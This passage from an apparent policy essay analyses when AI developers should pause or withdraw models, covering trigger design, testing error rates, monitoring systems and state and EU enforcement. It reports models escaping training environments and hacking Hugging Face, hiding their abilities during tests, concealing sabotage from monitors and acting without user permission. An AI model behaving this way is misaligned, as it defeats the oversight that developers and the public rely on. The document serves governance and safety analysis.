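so *p* must be above 20%. If a ready fallback cuts the harm from removal to 5 units, *p* need only be above 5%. These numbers are invented, but the first warning about a model is often weak, so a company with a good fallback could reasonably act much earlier.

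The three cases give this argument some support. OpenAI's April rollback went smoothly because the company had a familiar version to restore, and Fable 5's users could still turn to Anthropic's other models. Contracts could also help. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day suspension was too long for contract terms covering brief outages and too short for those covering permanent loss. The firm suggests remedies that increase with the length of the suspension, starting with notice and lower fees, then help moving elsewhere, and finally the right to cancel. O'Brien and colleagues propose that AI companies could pool the losses from withdrawals, as shipowners do with some of their risks.

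But a fallback model can have the same fault as the withdrawn one. In the night-time scenario, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that none of them would also secretly take computing power. An older model may also be unable to handle requests as long as the ones those customers have been sending. Users may also not want the substitute. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then reversed the decision within days because so many users objected.

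### Do any frameworks say when to withdraw a model?

Anthropic's framework once required withdrawing a released model as a last resort, but the current version doesn't, and neither does OpenAI's framework. xAI's framework uses the word "may", which permits withdrawal without requiring it. A promise not to "deploy" a model above a threshold, like the one in the Seoul commitments, could also apply to a model already on sale if a company counted each further day of sale as deployment. But a company that wanted to keep selling could read the promise as covering only new releases.

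The closest recent substitute is a proposal that Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned and is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

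By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since other models could produce the same results. The proposal would therefore probably have kept Fable 5 available. Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak would be one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. For jailbreaks this severe, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it doesn't say whether these could include withdrawing the model.

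## How can a trigger be written so that it fires in time?

A company has to set a trigger far enough below the dangerous level of capability that it can finish responding before a model reaches that level. It can estimate this margin from how fast models improve, how often it tests them and how long its safeguards take to build. It also has to decide how many false alarms it will accept, because a trigger that almost never misses a dangerous model will often stop a harmless one.

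### Lead time

Suppose that a company's best score for some dangerous ability doubles every four months, that it tests every three months, and that its safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test. Three months go by before the next test catches it, and the engineers then need another six. Over those nine months the ability doubles 9/4 times, so it grows by a factor of

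2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8.

The company must therefore set the trigger at least 4.8 times below the dangerous level, or at about 21% of it.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that even the most skilled testers cannot draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, and that companies should set their thresholds accordingly. If the true ability may be 1.5 times the measured one, the trigger has to be set at about one-seventh of the dangerous level. Other assumptions give very different figures.

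| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Distance below the dangerous level | If tests understate by a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4.8 times | 7.1 times |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times | 12 times |
| 4 months | 3 months | 12 months | 13.5 times | 20 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.2 times |
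| 4 months | 3 months | None, because training stops at once | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |

The bottom row applies to a company that stops training as soon as the trigger fires. Such a company can wait much longer before it acts, because the ability doesn't grow while the engineers work. A sensible framework would have two triggers. The first, about a factor of 7 below the dangerous level, would start work on the safeguards. The second, about a factor of 2.5 below it, would stop training if the safeguards weren't finished.

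Anthropic's first policy set its trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute and required a test at every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the trigger could therefore reach two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 to cover tests that understated the model's ability. This single buffer left no time for building safeguards, which takes months, but it was large enough because the company had promised to stop if a model reached the trigger.

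When Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, it said nobody knew how large one should be. The range in the table supports that. But in the same revision Anthropic began testing every six months instead of every three, which on the first row's assumptions raises the necessary buffer from 4.8 times to 8 times. Anthropic could have kept the calculation and published its best estimates of the inputs. A trigger worded in months, such as "when we expect a model to reach the dangerous level within nine months", adjusts automatically as those estimates change.

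All this assumes that abilities grow smoothly, and some don't. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. The risk from a model could therefore change within a threefold increase or less, before Anthropic's next test was due. OpenAI's first framework would catch a jump sooner, because it required tests at least every time effective compute doubled (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*).

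Frequent testing is practical only if most of the tests are quick and inexpensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models lag behind the best, starts with low-cost tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as hazard thresholds. A leading company could do the same, running quick tests every few weeks and saving long laboratory trials for models that do well on the quick tests.

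### Missed crossings and false alarms

Suppose a company runs three tests. Each one catches 80% of the models that have crossed a threshold and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that haven't, and their errors are independent. The company can stop when any one test is positive, or wait until two or all three are positive.

| The company stops if | True crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
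| Any one test is positive | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of three are positive | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three are positive | 51.2% | 0.1% |

The "any one" rule misses a dangerous model only if all three tests miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But it raises a false alarm if any test wrongly flags a harmless model, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time.

Which rule is better depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. If one model in ten has crossed the threshold, then over 1,000 rounds of testing the "any one" rule catches about 10 more dangerous models than "two of three" but raises about 219 more false alarms, or 23 for each extra catch. A company could hardly accept this if it had to abandon a model after every alarm, but it might if it only had to stop for two weeks while outsiders checked.

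Real tests are rarely independent, because the same people often design them and use the same methods to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose that half the time a shared weakness makes all three tests give the same result. The "any one" rule then catches 89.6% of crossings, so it misses 13 times as many as it would with independent tests, and "two of three" catches 84.8%. A fourth test of the same kind would help less than a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

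A model that behaves differently when it is being tested causes a worse problem. If one dangerous model in five recognises tests and hides its ability in all of them, no number of such tests will catch more than 80% of dangerous models. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could hide its ability when told to. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A trigger can go further and count an untrustworthy result as positive, so that a model doesn't look safer because it is better at hiding its ability.

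### Repeated looks in clinical trials

Medical researchers have been working on the problem of repeated tests since the 1960s. They check a drug trial's results several times so that they can stop early if the drug is killing people, or if it works so well that withholding it from the placebo group would be wrong. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm over five checks.

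A **stopping boundary** fixes in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look at the data, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version requires the same strength every time. With five looks, researchers stop if chance alone would produce such a result less than 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, its limit rises from about 0.0005% at the first to about 4% at the last.

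The same calculation applies to an AI company that tests every three months. Over a year, the "any one" rule above has a 72% chance of stopping a harmless model at least once, and "two of three" has an 11% chance. A company that hadn't worked this out beforehand would be surprised at how often its rule stopped it, and might conclude that the rule was faulty.

A boundary can also guard against a company that keeps retesting a model until it passes. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time, five attempts give that model a 67% chance of passing at least once. To keep the total at 20%, the chance of wrongly clearing the model on each attempt must be no more than about 4.4%. A company that wants five attempts should therefore have to use a much stricter test each time.

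Many trials also have an independent monitoring board, which sees results that are hidden from the sponsor and the doctors running the trial. One such board reviewed the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and many doctors expected them to save lives. Researchers stopped giving them in April 1989 after the board's review, when patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The board's members had no product to defend, unlike the managers who kept failing products on the market.

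The closest thing to a monitoring board at an AI company is a pilot OpenAI began on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from the reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi complains that this is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The assessors' announced role is to investigate and report, whereas a monitoring board receives the results first and recommends whether to continue.

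### Capability triggers and the perplexity limit

Most frameworks use capability triggers, which are meant to fire before anyone gets hurt. But someone must first think of the dangerous ability and design a test for it, and a model may acquire one that nobody was looking for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a more general measure. According to The Standard, he wants all developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

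A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gave a probability of 1/4 to the token that came next, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

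A small change in a model's log-perplexity can evidently accompany a large change in what the model can do. OpenAI has published this measure for its models, and PYMNTS reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and hacking emerged. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell from about 2.7 to 2.2, and the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 45%.

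Perplexity is useful for early warning because a developer can measure it continuously during pretraining, without waiting between tests. On the earlier assumptions, this reduces the necessary distance from 4.8 to 2.8 times, although nobody yet knows what level of perplexity would be dangerous. Pachocki also argues that surprising new abilities arise mainly from progress on compression, which is closely related to predicting text well, so tracking perplexity might give early warning of abilities that no one had thought to test for.

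He admits to several weaknesses, which Mint quotes. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest attainable value, or floor. If the floor for log-perplexity is 0.7, the fall from 0.99 to 0.8 covered about two-thirds of the distance to it, but if the floor is 0.5, it covered less than 40%. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller improvements will produce larger gains in intelligence, so limits set at equal steps would allow larger and larger gains between one limit and the next.

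The weakness over reasoning is the most serious for a trigger, because a developer could stay under a perplexity limit for years while making its models more dangerous through reinforcement learning. OpenAI stopped this kind of training in both of its pauses. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which, InfoCom reports, come from the company's internal code. OpenAI suggests that models should pass the first limit only if people can monitor them, since it finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. So far, Pachocki has proposed a quantity to measure and outlined a condition for restarting, but he hasn't said what the first limit would be, when it would apply or who would be the judge.

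Perplexity could still be useful as a filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends using computing power for this purpose. Perplexity would probably work better, because it also reflects pretraining improvements that require no extra computing power.

### Incidents and unanswered alerts

An incident trigger fires only after a model has done something it wasn't allowed to do. But an incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and the delay can be minutes instead of months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause could come an hour after detection.

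A response within an hour might have been quick enough to stop the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the records of that attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI built it after seeing that attack. In the September incident, which is better evidence, the monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

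In its September guidelines, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). Like the computer that sold players' shares in the Konstanz experiment, this system acts unless somebody intervenes. But an engineer can acknowledge an alert in seconds and then let the run continue for hours. The August rule was stricter on this point because staff had to establish that the alert was false. A better trigger would combine the two rules by pausing the run automatically unless somebody records in time why the alert was false.

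OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can carry out such a rule. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before producing each answer. Once a person or a monitoring model stops the job, Control Room refuses permission, and the model stops producing answers within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until engineers repair it, which prevents an attacker or a model from escaping the control by crashing the system.

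Incident triggers would fire earlier if near misses counted as incidents. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants companies to count any attempt or intention to misbehave, even if the safeguards held or the model gave up. But a company that must stop after every attempt has a reason not to look for them. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises a similar worry that rules that block deployment could discourage companies from running models on tasks where they might behave badly. Loan officers similarly avoided the ratings that brought closer oversight.

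### Failure to prove safety

A capability trigger fires when tests show danger, while a trigger based on a **safety case** fires when the company cannot show safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The difference between the triggers matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, could not show whether the risk from its models was low or high, so a safety-case trigger would have fired but a capability trigger would not have.

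OpenAI attempted this kind of trigger in its September guidelines, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", conceding that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Several senior people would review each case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any reviewer could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The reviewers would also receive written dissents as "pre-mortems", in which the writer assumes the run has gone badly and explains why.

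Giving each reviewer a veto works like the "any one" rule for tests, and it too helps less when the reviewers make the same mistakes. If each of three reviewers would block 60% of the runs that should be stopped, and they judge independently, at least one of them would block 94%. If shared hopes for the model lead them all to the same judgments, the figure falls to 60%. All three of OpenAI's reviewers are senior people in the same company. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all belong to one level of management. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites the *Challenger* launch, which engineers could advise against but not stop, and proposes giving each of four groups a button to halt work in an emergency.

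In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. An engineer argues that a jet engine is safe by citing decisions made throughout its design, with tests as one part of the evidence. In most AI safety cases, the company argues that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that such documents can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway.

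OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this criticism, since they apply during training. They don't cover use by staff or the public, which OpenAI reviews separately.

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. thezvi similarly says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Westover also thinks that a company which waits until a model is nearly dangerous may be unable to stop as quickly as it had hoped, and that rivals or spies could steal its methods even if it never released the model.

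If Westover is right that no convincing case is possible, an honest reviewer would reject every case for a sufficiently capable model. The trigger would then produce a very long pause, which he also lists as a danger, though a smaller one. Which of the two dangers occurs depends mainly on the reviewer. A company's own executives are more likely to approve too much, while outsiders who lose nothing from a delay may approve too little.

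### Elapsed time

A trigger based on elapsed time can fire without a test. Anthropic, for example, plans to wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay that set out this plan, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. The wait is meant to slow **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits to prevent this among five principles for legislation.

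The length of the wait limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year (365 ÷ 14), a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six, and the six-month lag that Westover suggests would allow two. Building a frontier model still takes months, so a 14-day wait barely slows today's pace. The 14-day wait would matter if AI systems could produce their successors in a few days, which is the future Amodei wants to prevent, but 26 generations a year would still be alarmingly fast.

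Drafters still have to define when the waiting period starts and what counts as helping. Anthropic could count from the end of training or from the first internal use, and a model could help its successor by writing code, generating training data or just grading another model's answers. The larger problem is that the wait is the same for every model, so it delays harmless models needlessly and ends on the fifteenth day even if a model is dangerous. It therefore works best as a minimum period in which testers can look for reasons to pause for longer.

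### The case for discretion

A fixed rule covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A trigger based on hacking or weapons, for example, would not have detected either fault. OpenAI's leaders also used their discretion in September, when they stopped far more work than any rule required.

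Rules can also become outdated. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change as engineers learn more. Westover thinks it would be best for a competent organisation to decide, at every point, how much AI research to do and what kind. He concludes that companies could never agree on this and legislators could never write it into law, so he proposes crude limits, such as his six-month lag.

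These are good reasons to let leaders stop when no rule requires it, but weaker reasons to let them continue when a rule requires a stop, since a company about to release a valuable model may be competent but has a stake in the outcome. A clause can leave the company free to stop at any time but require an outsider's published consent before it continues despite such a rule. Trial boards have a similar freedom to stop, since they treat stopping boundaries as guidance and can recommend a stop for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance.

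### A model clause

The following clause deals with hacking, so that the Astra episode can serve as a test of it. The numbers are illustrative.

1. *Quantity measured.* Every three months, and each time we double the computing power used to train a model, three outside teams will separately test whether it can take control of well-defended computer systems without human help. We will give them the model without its filters, and they will keep their tests secret from us and from each other.
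2. *Cut-off.* This clause applies if the model takes control of even one such system, if any team cannot trust its results because the model recognised the tests, or if the model gets out of its test environment.
3. *Judge.* Five people who neither work for us nor own our shares will form a board and receive the results when we do. They will decide within 14 days whether the clause applies. If they reach no decision, it applies.
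4. *Required action.* We will stop training the model and any model derived from it, and end all use of it by staff and customers. The board may exempt tests and safety training on machines with no internet connection.
5. *Deadline.* We will stop within 24 hours of the first report, or within one hour if the model has got out, without waiting for the board. Our systems will automatically cut off any job that is still running.
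6. *Restart condition.* If the board finds that the alarm was false, all work may resume at once. Otherwise, each activity may resume when an outside team has spent 500 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and the board has published its agreement with our safety case, along with any member's dissent.
7. *Rule for amendment.* We may change this clause with six months' public notice, but never while a stop is in force. We may always stop sooner, or for longer, than it requires.

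A companion clause would require the company to start building the safeguards nine months before it expects a model to reach the cut-off. The cut-off is set at one system because OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many". If "many" means at least three, a cut-off of one leaves roughly the margin of 2.5 calculated above.

At the error rates used earlier, testing four times a year under this clause would produce about one false alarm a year, and so about 15 days of unnecessary pauses, somewhat longer than OpenAI's September pause. A company could reduce this to less than two days a year by requiring two teams to agree, but it would then miss about one threshold crossing in ten instead of one in 125.

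Astra would clearly have triggered the clause. Any one of the well-defended systems that the model took over in testing would have been enough, so nobody would have had to decide how many count as "many". OpenAI announced its finding on 7 August 2026. Under the clause, all work on Astra would have stopped by the next day, whereas OpenAI paused only the activities that didn't meet its new security controls. Safety training could probably have continued, but only if outsiders granted an exemption. The board would have had to decide by 21 August, 11 days before OpenAI confirmed the level. OpenAI would also have needed the board's published agreement to restart its large training run on 28 August.

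The release might not have come much later. A team of five working full time would need two and a half weeks to spend 500 hours on the safeguards. If they had started on 21 August and the safeguards had held, OpenAI could have released Astra on about 8 September, five days later than it did. The board might not have agreed to the release, though. Astra refused most forbidden requests for help with hacking, but it could hide sabotage from its monitors when told to, and sensible people might have disagreed about whether that was acceptable in a public product.

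The companion clause would have been harder for OpenAI to keep. OpenAI would have had to start work on Critical safeguards in November 2025, three months before it deployed its first model rated High. Even if it had started in February 2026, when it deployed that model, the safeguards would have been roughly finished by August, after six months of work. Instead, OpenAI was still defining its security requirements in the weeks after the hack.

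The clause would have helped less with the hack itself. Its one-hour deadline starts only when somebody notices that a model has escaped, and OpenAI didn't expand the monitoring that might have detected the July escape until after the attack.

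## Who can make a company keep to its threshold?

The European Commission comes closest to being able to enforce a threshold, because it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in the European Union and impose a heavy fine if the developer refuses. California can fine a company for breaking the promises in its own safety framework, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but neither state can order a pause or withdrawal. Directors, shareholders, auditors and evaluators can also apply pressure, though most of them can expose a broken promise more easily than prevent one. Outsiders have enforced similar thresholds in banking and lending for decades, with mixed results.

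### Bank capital

A bank's **capital** is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors, or the public fund that insures them, lose anything. In the 1980s American supervisors let many savings institutions stay open after their capital had run out, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with **prompt corrective action**, which requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The table shows the levels adopted in 1992 for the simplest of the several ratios supervisors use, capital as a share of total assets.

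| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The supervisor must go further, for example by requiring a share sale or a merger |
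| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower definition of capital | The supervisor must normally take control of the bank within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital, or 5%. If it writes off $15 million of bad loans, it has $35 million of capital and $985 million of assets, or about 3.6%. It must then limit its growth and write a plan, even if its managers and supervisor both expect the trouble to pass.

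The financial crisis that began in 2007 tested these rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that every bank that failed after its capital level triggered the process had cost the insurance fund money. Avoiding such losses was one of the law's main aims. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

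The triggers fired late because capital is a lagging measure. It falls only when a bank admits that its loans have gone bad, and bankers can delay that, as the lending officers who avoided bad ratings did. The Office suggested raising the capital levels or adding triggers that would respond earlier, such as a heavy concentration in one kind of loan. Its comparison leaves out any banks that raised new capital in response to the rules and survived, so it can't establish that the law failed. It does show that forcing officials to act achieves little if the trigger comes too late, a fault that an AI law would share if it let officials step in only after an accident.

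### Loan covenants and self-policing

Lenders write triggers into private contracts. A **covenant** in a loan agreement might require the borrower to hold at least 1.5 times its short-term debts in assets it can quickly turn into cash. If the ratio falls to 1.4, the lender can demand the whole loan back, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. Few borrowers could repay at once, so the lender gains strong influence over how they run the business.

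In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared companies that narrowly breached a loan covenant with companies that narrowly complied. These companies are likely to be similar, so a sudden difference in their behavior probably comes from the breach itself. Companies in breach cut their investment by about 13%, mainly where lenders had the most reason to distrust the managers or knew the least about what the managers were doing.

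Breaches of loan covenants are common. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) found that between 10% and 20% of non-financial American companies reported one in any given year. Lenders often waive breaches, though they may charge a fee or tighten the terms in return. In a sample of 128 companies that Chen and Wei (1993) studied, lenders waived a little under half of the breaches.

A lender can use such a sensitive trigger because it can waive a breach that turns out to be a false alarm. Its own money is at risk, so it has reason to examine the borrower closely before granting a waiver. Most of the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no contract with its developer and can't bargain for a covenant. An investor or a cloud company could, but it would mainly want its money back, and a long pause might make that less likely.

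Environmental law offers a closer parallel to safety frameworks. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations and report them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which industrial facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities that regulators watched closely were more likely to follow through, especially if regulators also watched their competitors. Facilities that had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to keep it, while those with poor records were much less likely to.

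Short and Toffel could not assign inspections at random, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between the facilities. Still, their results suggest that inspection and voluntary promises work better together than either alone, and that self-policing is least effective at the careless companies that worry Anthropic.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put their models on the European market. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act uses the computing figure only to decide which models these rules cover, and it doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

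A Code of Practice published by the Commission in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. A company that signs it must sort risks into measurable tiers, decide which tiers are acceptable, and leave a margin for error. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must first reduce them, if necessary by measures such as holding back, withdrawing or recalling the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, so both have accepted a duty to withdraw a model in some circumstances, although neither company's main framework has a clause on withdrawal.

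The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission about a particular model. A company that ignores the Commission's demands risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in court.

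These powers have two gaps. First, the company itself initially judges whether a risk is acceptable, using tiers it drew up, so the Commission may learn of a bad judgement only after the release. Second, the power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns its availability in Europe and would be much harder to use against a training run in Texas, even though signatories to the Code agree not to continue development while the risk is unacceptable.

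### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a company's own framework enforceable. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each company chooses which capabilities to treat as dangerous and what to do about them.

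The law also helps outsiders find out whether a company is keeping its commitments. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also regularly send the Office summaries of the risks from internal use. The law protects employees who report certain dangers. It also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

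A company doesn't have to warn anyone before it changes its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, so it could drop a promise to pause and continue training for weeks before publishing either.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this wording. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, companies must describe their approach "in detail" and report an incident within 72 hours. The law expressly lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". It doesn't let private citizens sue over violations. Developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, but it mostly lists names, addresses and owners, so it isn't a safety licence.

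The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law, not the company, would have set that limit. The amendment removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

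| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company, in measurable tiers | The company | The company, "in detail" |
| When the company must stop | When it finds the risk unacceptable | When its own framework says so | When its own framework says so |
| Can an official order a stop? | The Commission can require a model's restriction or withdrawal | No | No |
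| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois also has a law, SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. He argues that such laws are no longer enough and that the government should be able to block a model, which implies that the Illinois law doesn't give it that power either.

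The American fines are too small financially to change a decision about a valuable model. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 13 minutes of sales, while the same company could owe the EU $1.2 billion. A company that broke several promises could owe several state fines, and a fine may also hurt the company by proving publicly that it broke its word.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

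Under a law that only punishes broken promises, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to make vague ones. For example, one company might promise to stop training within 72 hours if more than 10% of novices pass a weapons trial, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The second promise is so vague that the company could hardly break it, so only the first company is exposed to fines, although it is doing more for safety.

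Companies have already begun to separate what they promise regulators from what they say elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it, not the older *Preparedness Framework*, is the company's official framework under California law. Its top tier for hacking is defined almost the same way as the older document's Critical level, which calls for a halt to development. But its safeguards section promises only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The section allows the company to approve further development when the risk is acceptable, which may imply a halt when it isn't, but it never says so. The framework also describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which would be hard for a prosecutor to prove wrong.

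OpenAI explains that the legal document meets baseline requirements while the older one covers practices that go beyond them. This division is reasonable, but it means California's duty to comply may not cover OpenAI's clearest promise to stop. A prosecutor might still use the ban on misleading statements, which covers what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, just before the California law took effect. thezvi sees it as proof that a company will write one framework for the law and another "for real". Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's legal version has nothing binding on internal use, which fits this reading.

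It is harder to blame the law for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its main promise to pause. The law had taken effect less than two months earlier, so the timing fits, but Anthropic had been loosening the promise since 2024 and gave other plausible reasons for dropping it. OpenAI left its own promise to halt in place. So far, there is more evidence that companies keep their firmest promises out of the enforceable document than that they delete them.

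Supporters of these laws can answer that a legislature can set minimum contents for a framework. California requires companies to address ten topics, including internal use. New York's phrase "in detail" may prevent companies from saying very little, and officials might use the act's rulemaking provision to define how much detail is enough. The EU's Code goes furthest, because it requires measurable risk tiers and specifies what a company must do when the risk is unacceptable.

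Minimum content rules got OpenAI to write about two more risks but to define tiers for only one of them. Its legal document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, two categories in the EU's Code that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't track separately. The document describes three tiers for loss of control but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

They also created commitments to enforce. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no loss-of-control rating for Astra. That complaint would have been much weaker if OpenAI had never promised to rate that risk.

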